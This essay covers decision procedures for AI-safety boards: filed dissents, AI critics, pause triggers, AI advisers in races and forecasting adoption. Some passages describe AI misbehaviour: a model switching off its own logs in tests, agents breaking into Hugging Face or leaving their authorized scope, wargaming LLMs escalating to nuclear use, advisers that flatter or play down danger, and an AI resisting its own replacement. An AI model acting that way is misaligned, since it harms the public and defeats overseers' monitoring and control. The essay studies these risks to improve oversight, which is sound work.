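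Removing names from the list lets members judge a reason apart from its author's rank. But some ways of hiding the author can make people feel less safe disagreeing. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose pay supposedly depended on the seniors' evaluation. In half of the groups, the junior could send objections privately to an AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors' sense that they could safely disagree was 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 in discussions without AI, probably because colleagues discount an objection when an AI delivers it.

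It may be better for every member to submit reasons on the same form, with the group knowing that all the reasons come from colleagues. Lee and colleagues didn't test this. It also gives weak protection in a group of five, where a remark about the logging system identifies the one person who runs it. For that person to speak candidly, the board still needs a chair who doesn't punish candor.

### Appoint a critic, or simulate one

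Groups have long asked one member to play devil's advocate. In Charlan Nemeth's experiments, these role-players did worse than people who really disagreed. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the reasons. Listeners find authentic dissent more powerful, and the role-player may worry about being accepted by the group. An AI critic has no standing to lose, but it doesn't solve the authenticity problem.

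Chiang and colleagues tested AI critics with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a second AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. Each critic challenged either the group's majority view or the advice, and either only asked questions at the start or joined in the discussion.

Only the critic that joined in and challenged the advice significantly improved accuracy. Groups with this critic did about 0.14 standard deviations better than groups without a critic, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.047) in a study that compared four critics. None of the critics significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. The critics that challenged the majority had no clear effect on accuracy, which is discouraging for boards that want to protect a minority.

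The people who worked with the most effective critic rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than people without a critic did. A board that judged critics by how members felt afterward could easily drop the most effective one.

The largest gain comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 138 groups of three on a hidden-profile hiring task. In some groups, an AI that didn't know the right answer summarized the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too fast. With its help 56.5% of groups succeeded, compared with 32.6% without it. Members of every group had recorded a first choice before talking, so the 32.6% figure also shows that recording a choice first isn't enough alone.

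A board should be careful about copying this tool, because nobody knows how much of the gain came from the critic and how much from the summaries and nudges. The study counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a group with two correct votes failed. The AI-assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, and some of their gain may have come from a last holdout giving in. Giving in helps when the majority is right, but a tool that increases agreement could also produce more unanimous mistakes.

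Lee and colleagues also tried a critic that only raised its own counterarguments. It increased juniors' satisfaction with the decision by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and made them feel less marginalized, but their sense of safety hardly changed. One junior said that with the AI disagreeing too, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group". Only 12 juniors worked with this critic. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similar findings, but probably from some of the same participants, so it adds little evidence. Across the whole experiment, groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The task had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the critic improved decisions.

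These results suggest looking for a real dissenter first and using an AI critic as a supplement to challenge a particular recommendation or assumption. One or a few AI critics should be enough. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people received advice from AI panels. Small panels improved accuracy over a single AI, but larger ones gave no further benefit.

### Decide, then file the dissent

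Members should vote in writing and at the same time, under a rule they agreed on beforehand. If the board sends its decision to someone higher up, the objections should go with it, in the objectors' own words. Thiokol's engineers gave a reason for their advice and a specific temperature, 53°F, but the final decision-makers never saw either.

A filed dissent is most useful when it makes a prediction. Suppose a board releases a model over one member's objection:

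> The model switched off its logs in test 14, and nobody has repeated the test. I estimate a 30% chance that the model does this in real use by June 1, while the majority estimates 5%.

Suppose a dissenter puts the chance of a failure at 30% and the majority puts it at 5%. If the failure happens, the evidence favors the dissenter's estimate by 6 to 1 (0.30/0.05). If it doesn't, the evidence favors the majority's estimate by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.95/0.70). It would take about six such outcomes without a failure to count against the dissenter as heavily as one failure would count in their favor. Managers who say "you were wrong last time" after a single outcome without a failure are reading too much into it.

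The board also has to be able to detect the event. A model that switches off its own logs may leave no record of it, so someone has to set up a separate monitor before June 1. If the board accepts the objection and holds the model back, nobody will learn what would have happened after a release. The members who wanted to release it can then file the dissent, for example by predicting that eight more weeks of testing will find nothing.

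Written dissents are a risk to the organization because lawyers and journalists may obtain them after an accident, so managers may prefer that nobody write anything down. A board can reduce that temptation by making dissent forms routine, so that filing one doesn't look like an accusation.

### When to stop listening

Hearing dissent takes time, and someone who wants to block a decision can always find another objection, so a right to file a dissent shouldn't amount to a veto. An objection should delay a decision only if the objector can name a fact or test that might change the decision and learning the answer is worth the delay. A member with only a vague worry should get help turning it into something the group can check.

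Suppose repeating the logging test would cause 2 units of harm through delay, a failure after release would cause 60, and the test would catch a real fault 80% of the time (invented numbers). The expected benefit of repeating the test is then 0.8 × 60 = 48 units multiplied by the probability of a fault.

| | Value by the majority's estimate | Value by the dissenter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First repeat | 2.4 | 14.4 |
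| Second repeat, after one clean result | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Third repeat, after two clean results | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Even by the majority's estimates, the first repeat is worth the delay, so the board should run it. The two sides disagree about whether a second is worth it, so the board has to choose and record the losing view. Even by the dissenter's estimates, a third is not worth the delay, and the board should then stop hearing the objection unless someone brings new evidence. The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. If they tend to miss the same problems, the dissenter can fairly ask for a different test, but not for another repeat of the same one.

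A crisis team with an hour to act can't run a test, but it can still collect written judgments, which takes a few minutes.

### Dissent from people who want to go faster

A lone dissenter may want to take more risk than the rest of the group. Lee and colleagues told their junior participants to favor the risky option, so their AI critic's support for the minority went to the person arguing for more risk. On a safety committee where four members want to wait, the same procedure protects the fifth member, who wants to release now. That person may be right, for instance if the delay would leave users with an older and less safe model. A procedure that protected only cautious dissent would also lose the trust of everyone else in the group.

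Whether protecting dissent helps careful or racing actors depends on which way the group already leans. In a laboratory hurrying to beat a rival, the doubts people keep to themselves are mostly about safety, so protecting dissent should favor caution. In a regulator that blocks everything by habit, it would make the group less cautious. It also helps any group decide better, including a laboratory that wants to find a flaw before it delays the launch.

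An unconditional racer can go through all five steps, file the objections, launch anyway, and then cite the file as evidence that it listened. Funders can make this harder by supporting the procedure only in groups that have the power to delay a release, and by asking that an outside evaluator read the filed dissents and check the predictions.

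## Use decision support to slow a decision that should be slow

A written dissent helps only if the board has time to act on it. Some decisions benefit from extra time, but others get worse the longer they are delayed.

Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once strangers have copied them, nobody can take them back. In this example, with invented numbers, the laboratory estimates a 20% chance that publishing is a mistake, and a mistake would mean a loss of 20 units. A month of study would cut the chance of a mistake to 10%, but the delay would mean a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units if the laboratory publishes now and 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units if it studies first. Economists call this kind of choice a real option, because a laboratory that waits can still publish later.

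Changing one number at a time can reverse the answer.

| Decision | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 4 | 3 |
| Update a model on the laboratory's own servers, where a mistake costs only 5 because staff can undo it | 1 | 1.5 |
| Stop an AI agent that is spreading through other people's computers, where delay costs 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Publish the weights after a month in which nobody studies anything | 4 | 5 |

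In the third case, the team should shut the agent down first and investigate afterward, since it can always restart a server. Even for the weights, waiting longer soon stops being worthwhile. A second month that cut the chance of error from 10% to 5% would reduce the expected loss from error by 1 unit, which is no more than the loss from the delay.

In a race, a rival might publish first, so the laboratory could lose 3 instead of 1 by delaying for the month, and it would do better to publish now. If the rival agreed to wait too, the loss would fall back to 1 and studying would again be the better choice. If publishing proves a mistake, the laboratory may also bear only 5 of the 20 lost, and strangers the rest. A tool that counts only the laboratory's own losses will then correctly recommend hurrying. A funder could insist that the tool show a second calculation that counts everyone's losses.

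### Briefings, scenarios and warnings

Many buyers want decision support that saves time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an AI system called Maven to match an Iraq War targeting unit that needed over two thousand support staff. During the war against Iran, the US military reportedly used Maven to bring senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. Similar tools can slow a decision if users spend the saved time thinking.

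An automatic briefing gathers the relevant facts before a meeting without anyone asking. It can slow a hasty board by starting with what nobody knows yet, when the answer might arrive and what the board would lose by waiting for it. But if the briefing saves two days of preparation, the chair may simply hold the vote two days earlier. A rule that the vote comes at least a week after the briefing would prevent that.

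Scenario planning explores what might happen and why, and it usually takes workshops and a lot of expert time. Forethought sketches an automated version. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and the system runs hundreds of simulations in ordinary language. AI models play the main actors, and another AI, as game master, judges the effect of each move. The system then reports how often each outcome occurred and which events affected the outcome.

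A laboratory could use those events to decide in advance what should make it stop. It could also adjust its assumptions until most of the simulations end well, and show the board the result as a reason to go ahead. Forethought warns that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that a bias in the game master would distort everything that follows. A board should therefore use such a tool for ideas about how a plan could fail, and give little weight to its percentages.

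In a premortem, members imagine that the decision has already failed and write down why. Everyone has to supply a reason, which makes doubts easier to voice. An AI can list twenty causes of failure, each with a remedy, in under a minute, but all those remedies may make the plan look safer than it is. Members should write their own reasons before consulting the AI and put someone in charge of each remedy before the vote.

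A tool could also warn people about a choice they may regret, as some email programs do when a message mentions a missing attachment. The warnings would depend on whose regrets the developers used to train it. Executives who once lost a market to a faster rival may regret caution more than haste, and a tool trained on their records would recommend launching. People can also make errors of omission, which Kahn and colleagues describe as failing to act because an automated system raised no alert. A board that gets used to warnings may start to treat their absence as approval.

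### Think first, then look at the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the approach to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgment.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing designs on 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

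| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut reliance on wrong advice by a quarter, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, 26% of the forcing group and 30% of the explanation group followed the wrong advice, a gap that could be due to chance. The workers found the forcing designs more complex but were only slightly less willing to use them, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Workers who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a buyer who chooses a tool by user satisfaction may get the one that misleads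 users most.

The three designs did about equally well, so a board can use the one that fits its meetings. Recording a choice before opening the AI's advice takes a few minutes, and members who already write down private judgments are doing most of this. Buçinca and colleagues tested decisions about dinner plates, so the percentages would probably differ for a release decision.

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge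 and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Switching isn't always a mistake, but the pattern suggests that people with a little familiarity with AI can be easier to sway than people with none.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Training may explain the gap, but the surveys took place three years apart and the researchers can't prove the cause.

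Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This error can also be fatal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. So besides learning to distrust AI, decision-makers need a way to notice when it is right.

People may check a decision aid less often as its advice improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A board that has followed good advice fifty times may not look closely at the fifty-first recommendation, even if acting on it would be irreversible.

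### How AI advisers behave in a simulated crisis

Making people think first helps less if the tool keeps recommending drastic steps. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which language models played eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of the game.

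Elbaum and Panter reran the game's neutral scenario with one small model that had little safety training. When they told it to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

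These fixes are useful and easy to apply, but the user controls them. An aggressive official could leave out the instruction to de-escalate or tell the model to escalate. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always gave in would have scored perfectly.

Newer models still escalate, although how far depends on the setting. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. He scored actions on a ladder from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war, with tactical nuclear use starting at 450. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline. In games with one, its median peak was 900, and the model used tactical nuclear weapons every time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder.

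Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the jump. The models were also competing to win rather than advising someone. Even so, anyone who consults an AI in a crisis should leave out deadlines that aren't real.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, come closer to testing advice. They asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether people would have recommended such threats less often.

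The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks once could be advised to make a threat when a second attempt would have advised restraint. Asking five times takes little effort, and disagreement among the answers is a good reason to slow down. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

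The list of options also matters. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The original list offered only cooperation or refusal, so it left out the option a conditional cooperator would most want to consider.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule of the form "if a test shows X, we stop until Y". People should agree on it early, because by the time a bad result arrives the launch date is close and everyone has reasons to explain the result away. For example:

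> If the model switches off its own logs in any test, we will not release it until outside testers have run 500 more tests without seeing this happen.

Both halves of this rule can be checked. If the model still switched off its logs in 0.6% of tests, there would be only about a 5% chance of 500 clean tests in a row. A rule to pause "until we are satisfied that the problem is fixed" would let the launch team end the pause whenever it liked.

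A racing laboratory can treat staying below a trigger as permission to release. If the rule blocks a release at a 5% failure rate, a team that measures 4.8% may launch without further discussion, and a team that measures 6% may adjust the model against that particular test until it passes. The rule should therefore state that passing the test isn't enough to approve a release, and someone outside the launch team should run the test.

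Whether a company's pause rule holds depends heavily on who can change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new rule is weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut safety is greatest.

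OpenAI's safety framework defines a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. On August 7 the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached that level, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and began a limited release two days later. Reaching the threshold changed how staff worked on the model and who could use its full abilities, but it didn't stop a release within a month.

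Accidents led to broader pauses. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July, the company kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold until August 28. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI will resume only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. Outsiders can't check whether this condition has been met, because OpenAI alone decides when it is confident.

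The clearest case of a test stopping a launch came later that month. OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Would a trustworthy AI adviser tell people to stop?

Dai suggests that AIs with enough strategic sense might also help people arrange a pause. Leaders already ask AI systems for advice and will probably rely on them more as they improve. They may ask about runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can check them. If this is as dangerous as many researchers fear, a competent and honest AI adviser would warn any leader who asked. Rival leaders with equally good advisers would get the same warning, and each would know the others had heard it,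 which would make an agreement to pause easier.

An AI that builds its successor might also have a self-interested reason to object, because the successor would replace it. That stake would make its advice less trustworthy, even when the advice is cautious.

The companies that develop these advisers often want to automate AI research. They could train a model to play down the danger, perhaps unintentionally, by rewarding answers that reassure customers. An outside tester could check for this by giving the adviser identical facts about its developer and a competitor, then seeing whether it recommends a pause for only one.

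Advisers may also flatter. A chief executive who says "we're excited to launch next month" may get a lower estimate of the danger than one who says "we're thinking of waiting". Asking the question both ways would reveal the difference. A good adviser would act more like a doctor, who puts the patient's health ahead of what the patient wants to hear and also has duties to the public.

Different users may also rely on different advisers. In the two-developer game, suppose developer A's adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.25 and developer B's puts it at 0.1. B races, because at 0.1 racing is its better choice whatever A does. If A knows the estimate B received, A races too. One reassuring adviser is therefore enough to make both developers race despite the other's warning, and a developer who wants to race can look for an adviser that gives a low estimate.

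Even two honest advisers who agree about the danger may not stop a race. If both put the risk at 0.25, an adviser who serves only developer A's interests should still tell A to race unless A is at least 83% confident that developer B will hold back. Slowing the race therefore requires an adviser that gives weight to everyone's safety, or one that both developers consult.

Two laboratories could ask the same adviser the question, agree on the facts it receives and publish its answer. When the danger is above the 0.2 threshold, a public recommendation for both to hold back gives each a reason to comply, as long as it expects the other to. As with an AI auditor, neither laboratory is likely to trust an adviser that the other trained, so someone independent would have to build and run it.

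## Find out who will adopt a tool first, and change the order

Suppose someone builds an independent adviser that rival laboratories can share, but a year after each laboratory bought a private one. By then each laboratory trusts its own, and the regulator still has none. A tool's effect on a race depends on who has it at each stage, so a funder should ask who will use it first as well as who might use it eventually.

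You can roughly predict who will adopt a tool first by asking who gains privately from better foresight, who can pay for the computing, and who can act on the tool's answer. The entries below are judgments about typical users.

| User | Gains privately | Can pay for computing | Can act on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Yes, in money and within days | Yes | Yes, in seconds |
| AI company | Yes, if it helps the company win | Yes, it runs its own models | Yes, within weeks |
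| Military | Yes, in operations | Yes, once it has a contract | Yes, commanders give orders |
| Intelligence agency | The agency does, but its analysts may not | Yes | Only by persuading someone else |
| AI regulator | Little, since the public gets the benefit | Rarely | Sometimes, after months of procedure |
| Diplomat | Little | Rarely | Only if the other side agrees |
| Campaign group | Little | No | Only by persuading someone else |

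Most of the users at the bottom of the table are careful actors, and the prediction is that they will adopt late.

### Trading firms came quickly, mainly for sports

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Combined monthly trading on the two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). For July, The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) gives $50.6 billion, while DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* (2026) gives $19.06 billion.

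Part of that gap may come from the counting method. Pew, which uses The Block's data, counts every contract at $1 whatever the buyer paid, so someone who spends $50 on a thousand five-cent contracts adds $1,000 to the total.

Professional firms have quickly begun trading on prediction markets. Chernikova's *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (2026) uses the company's own figures to report that institutional trading rose from $622.7 million in April to $26.3 billion in October. The number of institutional accounts that had traded rose from 312 to 822. Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) reports that major trading firms have set up dedicated desks.

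Little of this trading concerns anything a regulator would ask about. Sports contracts and combined bets made up about 85% of all Kalshi trading in the 30 days before November 20, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist who studies these markets, told Chernikova that some institutions profit from small traders' mistakes, such as paying too much for longshots. Even the 2026 US midterms drew only $2.7 billion in trading, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). That is about a twentieth of The Block's figure for July alone.

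Money isn't always enough to bring in users, even in finance. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, first offered event contracts to its longtime power and gas clients and expected a few small trial trades, but nobody made one. The first customer was a hedge fund run by a friend of one of the broker's directors.

When traders adopt first, others can read the prices for free. The asset manager Franklin Templeton takes no positions on specific events but uses market prices in its investment analysis. A regulator could do the same, but only on questions that traders find worth betting on. If traders bet on a question such as a laboratory's next release date, the laboratory's rivals could read the price too.

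### Accurate forecasts that went unused

From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence community ran an internal prediction market that was free for analysts and traded in points instead of money. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, but the agencies mostly ignored the market. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report one official's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it.

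IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, also paid for a forecasting contest from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, identified the first superforecasters. None of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the contest's forecasts in a finished report.

The researchers asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied.

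| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, and no office was in charge of them | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platform was hard to use | 8% |
| People didn't trust methods they couldn't follow | 8% |

These opinions come mostly from people who already had some connection with forecasting, but the details are convincing. A market gives a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's, and it leaves a record of who was wrong. No office wanted to own the market, and one official said that in government, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA, whose job is research, and the funding ran out in 2020.

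A veteran of the Good Judgment Project thinks this explanation is too kind to forecasters. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* argues that even enthusiastic leaders usually shouldn't set up either one. A contest needs precise questions, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, while the leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea. The contest also can't warn of a danger that nobody thought to ask about. The writer now works on an alternative, briefings by proven forecasters, so he or she has some interest in this conclusion.

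Several interviewees partly agreed. One said that few high-stakes foreign policy choices depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That may be true of foreign policy, but in the two-developer game the difference between 10% and 25% determines whether mutual restraint is possible. People are most likely to use forecasts when someone has already worked out which number would change the decision.

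The market's accuracy is also in dispute. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that it was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But the reports rarely stated numbers, so five outside analysts had to infer them. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, thought the claim premature. Officials who ignored the market may have been less foolish than people usually assume.

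In Britain, the government office that oversees intelligence assessment runs a forecasting contest called Cosmic Bazaar. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, in The Economist, reports that in about its first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made over 10,000 forecasts, though only about 200 took part regularly. INFER (2023) reports that by February 2023 the contest had 2,000 forecasters and was comparing results with an American program. Having a government office in charge may help it avoid the American market's fate, but these figures measure participation, and a funder would want to know how many decisions the forecasts changed.

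### Militaries, AI companies and regulators

Armed forces adopt a tool quickly when it speeds up something they already do. The American soldiers who used Maven didn't have to persuade anyone that faster targeting was useful, but a forecast that an operation will fail has no obvious group of users.

AI companies have the strongest position, because they can use a model before anyone else can buy it. OpenAI's staff had its Astra model at least 27 days before the first customers did. Outsiders find it hard to measure what a company does with such a lead, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show.

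An organisation's size also affects whether it can adopt a tool. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* puts the cost of an internal contest at six figures or more, and says most people don't enjoy forecasting. A firm with 100,000 employees can run a contest with the hundred or so who are keenest, but at the same rate a regulator with 2,000 staff would find only two.

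Governments have tried forecasting tools on a small scale. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes how the State Department's narcotics and law enforcement bureau used Good Judgment's tournaments. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by the director of a British forecasting consultancy, mentions workshops and small projects with the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the science department. The same consultancy has worked with leading AI laboratories, and teaching both governments and laboratories to forecast doesn't change which of them is better placed to act.

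### What keeps careful users late

Computing costs favor users who can turn an answer into money. Suppose a thorough analysis, with hundreds of simulations, costs $2,000 (all the numbers here are invented). A trading firm with $50 million at stake that improves its return by 0.1% gains $50,000. A regulator that lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point saves the public $1 million, but none of that money is added to its budget. If it has $10,000 a year to spend on analyses, it can buy five. The regulator's analysis is worth twenty times as much as the trading firm's, but the firm will buy far more of them.

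Falling prices would shorten the delay but not remove it. If the price dropped to $200, the regulator could buy fifty analyses, but a laboratory could also buy ten times as many as before. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organizations to be the main users of its forecasting and scenario tools at first, because these may need large computing budgets and a lot of the user's time.

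Trust depends on a track record, and some tools build one faster than others. A trader learns within days whether a forecast made money, but it may take years to find out whether a system that checks treaty compliance missed something. Accuracy tables may not persuade officials, though. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that a few stories about forecasts changing a senior official's decision would do more than any rigorous study.

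Somebody inside the organization also has to want the tool. Forethought points out that a tool can be good for an organization without being in the interest of anyone who works there, and that someone must risk their reputation and budget on it. The interviewees agreed. One said that if a senior reader asked to see the crowd's forecast in each report, analysts would start supplying it.

The tool then has to get through procurement. Lawfare calls the gap between a promising research project and a program with its own budget line the "valley of death", and many US forecasting projects ended there. Secrecy rules can add to the delay. Half of the 18 interviewees who had a view wanted future platforms to be entirely unclassified, which makes it easier to recruit forecasters and share results, while three wanted them entirely classified to prevent leaks.

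### Lock-in to an early tool

Once a tool is in place, it can be hard to remove. The trust lock-in that Forethought warns about can happen even with an honest product, because people tend to trust what others have already adopted.

Suppose 60 offices use the same misinformation tracker, and a better one comes along. Switching would be worth 10 to each office, but retraining staff and running a new tender would cost 15, so none of them switch. If they could take their records with them and rely on an outside comparison of the two products, the cost might fall to 6, and they would all switch. A funder can therefore weaken lock-in without building a better product, by insisting on portable records and paying for the comparison. The comparison should come from outside because an office should never rely on its current tool to judge whether to replace it.

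Forethought doubts that adopting early makes bad lock-in more likely, since some product will get the first-mover advantage anyway. If everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, the advantage goes to someone who doesn't. The argument is reasonable, but it resembles a laboratory's claim that it must race because a less careful rival would otherwise win. It needs the same safeguard, an independent judgment of whether the early entrant is more trustworthy.

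Automated research could make all this happen faster. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that reasoning tools were until recently limited mainly by the quality of the underlying models, and are now limited mainly by how much work people put into developing them. As AI takes over more of that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build these tools easily. There are early signs of this in forecasting, where the AI that won September's Metaculus Cup took its developer under 150 hours to build. The harder problems will be getting people to trust the right tool and checking its answers where the truth is difficult to establish.

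This would take away an advantage that careful actors have. Building a good misinformation tracker today takes editorial judgment and knowledge of the subject, which Forethought thinks responsible organizations tend to have more of, while anyone who can pay can get computing power. It is therefore worth starting now on the work that automation won't speed up much, such as earning an agency's trust or collecting records of how experienced people made decisions.

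### Will the market supply these tools anyway?

One view is that charity can add little to forecasting and negotiation tools because someone will sell them anyway. Politicians want to know which policies will be popular, and companies would pay for help negotiating mergers. On this view, donors should instead support AI that does safety and governance research, which fewer companies would pay for. For example, donors could fund the collection of notes, drafts and meeting records to train it.

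The reply is that profitable tools may not be the ones that matter most for avoiding catastrophe, and that the same argument would apply to safety research. Whoever is winning the race also wants a system it can control, so the market might supply that research too.

Forethought expects a split, in which the market serves businesses first and leaves diplomacy, public oversight and confidential verification waiting.

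There is a strong case for leaving forecasting to the market, since trading firms are spending heavily and Forethought itself thinks there is probably enough appetite for investment. For verification and oversight, Forethought's prediction seems more plausible, though it rests on reasoning about incentives and not on adoption data. Neither view covers what happened with the American intelligence market, which was free to its users and still went unused. Paying for software wouldn't have fixed that, but paying someone to bring the forecasts to each decision might have.

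### Five ways to change the order

**Subsidized access** suits users who already want a tool and can't afford it. To use invented figures, suppose a donor gives 20 regulators 500 analyses a year each, at $100 apiece. The computing would cost $1 million a year. Specialists in all 20 agencies, who turn policy questions into forecasts and take the answers to the right meetings, might cost another $3 million. A donor who pays only for the computing risks repeating the American experience. A subsidy should also expire, or the donor may pay for something the agency would have bought itself.

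**Open and auditable tools** let outsiders check whether a product deserves trust. The best example is Community Notes, which outsiders can rerun. A developer can also keep control of who runs a system while letting approved auditors inspect it and keeping a record of each answer for investigators to consult in a dispute. This takes auditors' time and carries some risk of leaks.

**Public scoreboards** cost less than building tools, and Forethought suggests them for organizations that have good incentives but little money. They address a concern of 48% of interviewees, who thought that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests already provide scoreboards for short-range questions. But a laboratory can use a scoreboard to find the best forecaster as easily as a regulator can, so new scoreboards are most useful for tools that careful actors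 need and racers don't, such as systems that detect false compliance records.

**Pilots in neglected institutions** give a tool both a track record and an advocate inside the institution. Forethought proposes working with an inspector general, an official who investigates a US agency from within. The tool would review documents the agency has withheld from the public and judge whether its legal reasons for withholding them are valid. The inspector general already has the right to see those documents, so the law doesn't have to change. Developers could first test the software on old cases whose internal records later became public, such as the Enron emails.

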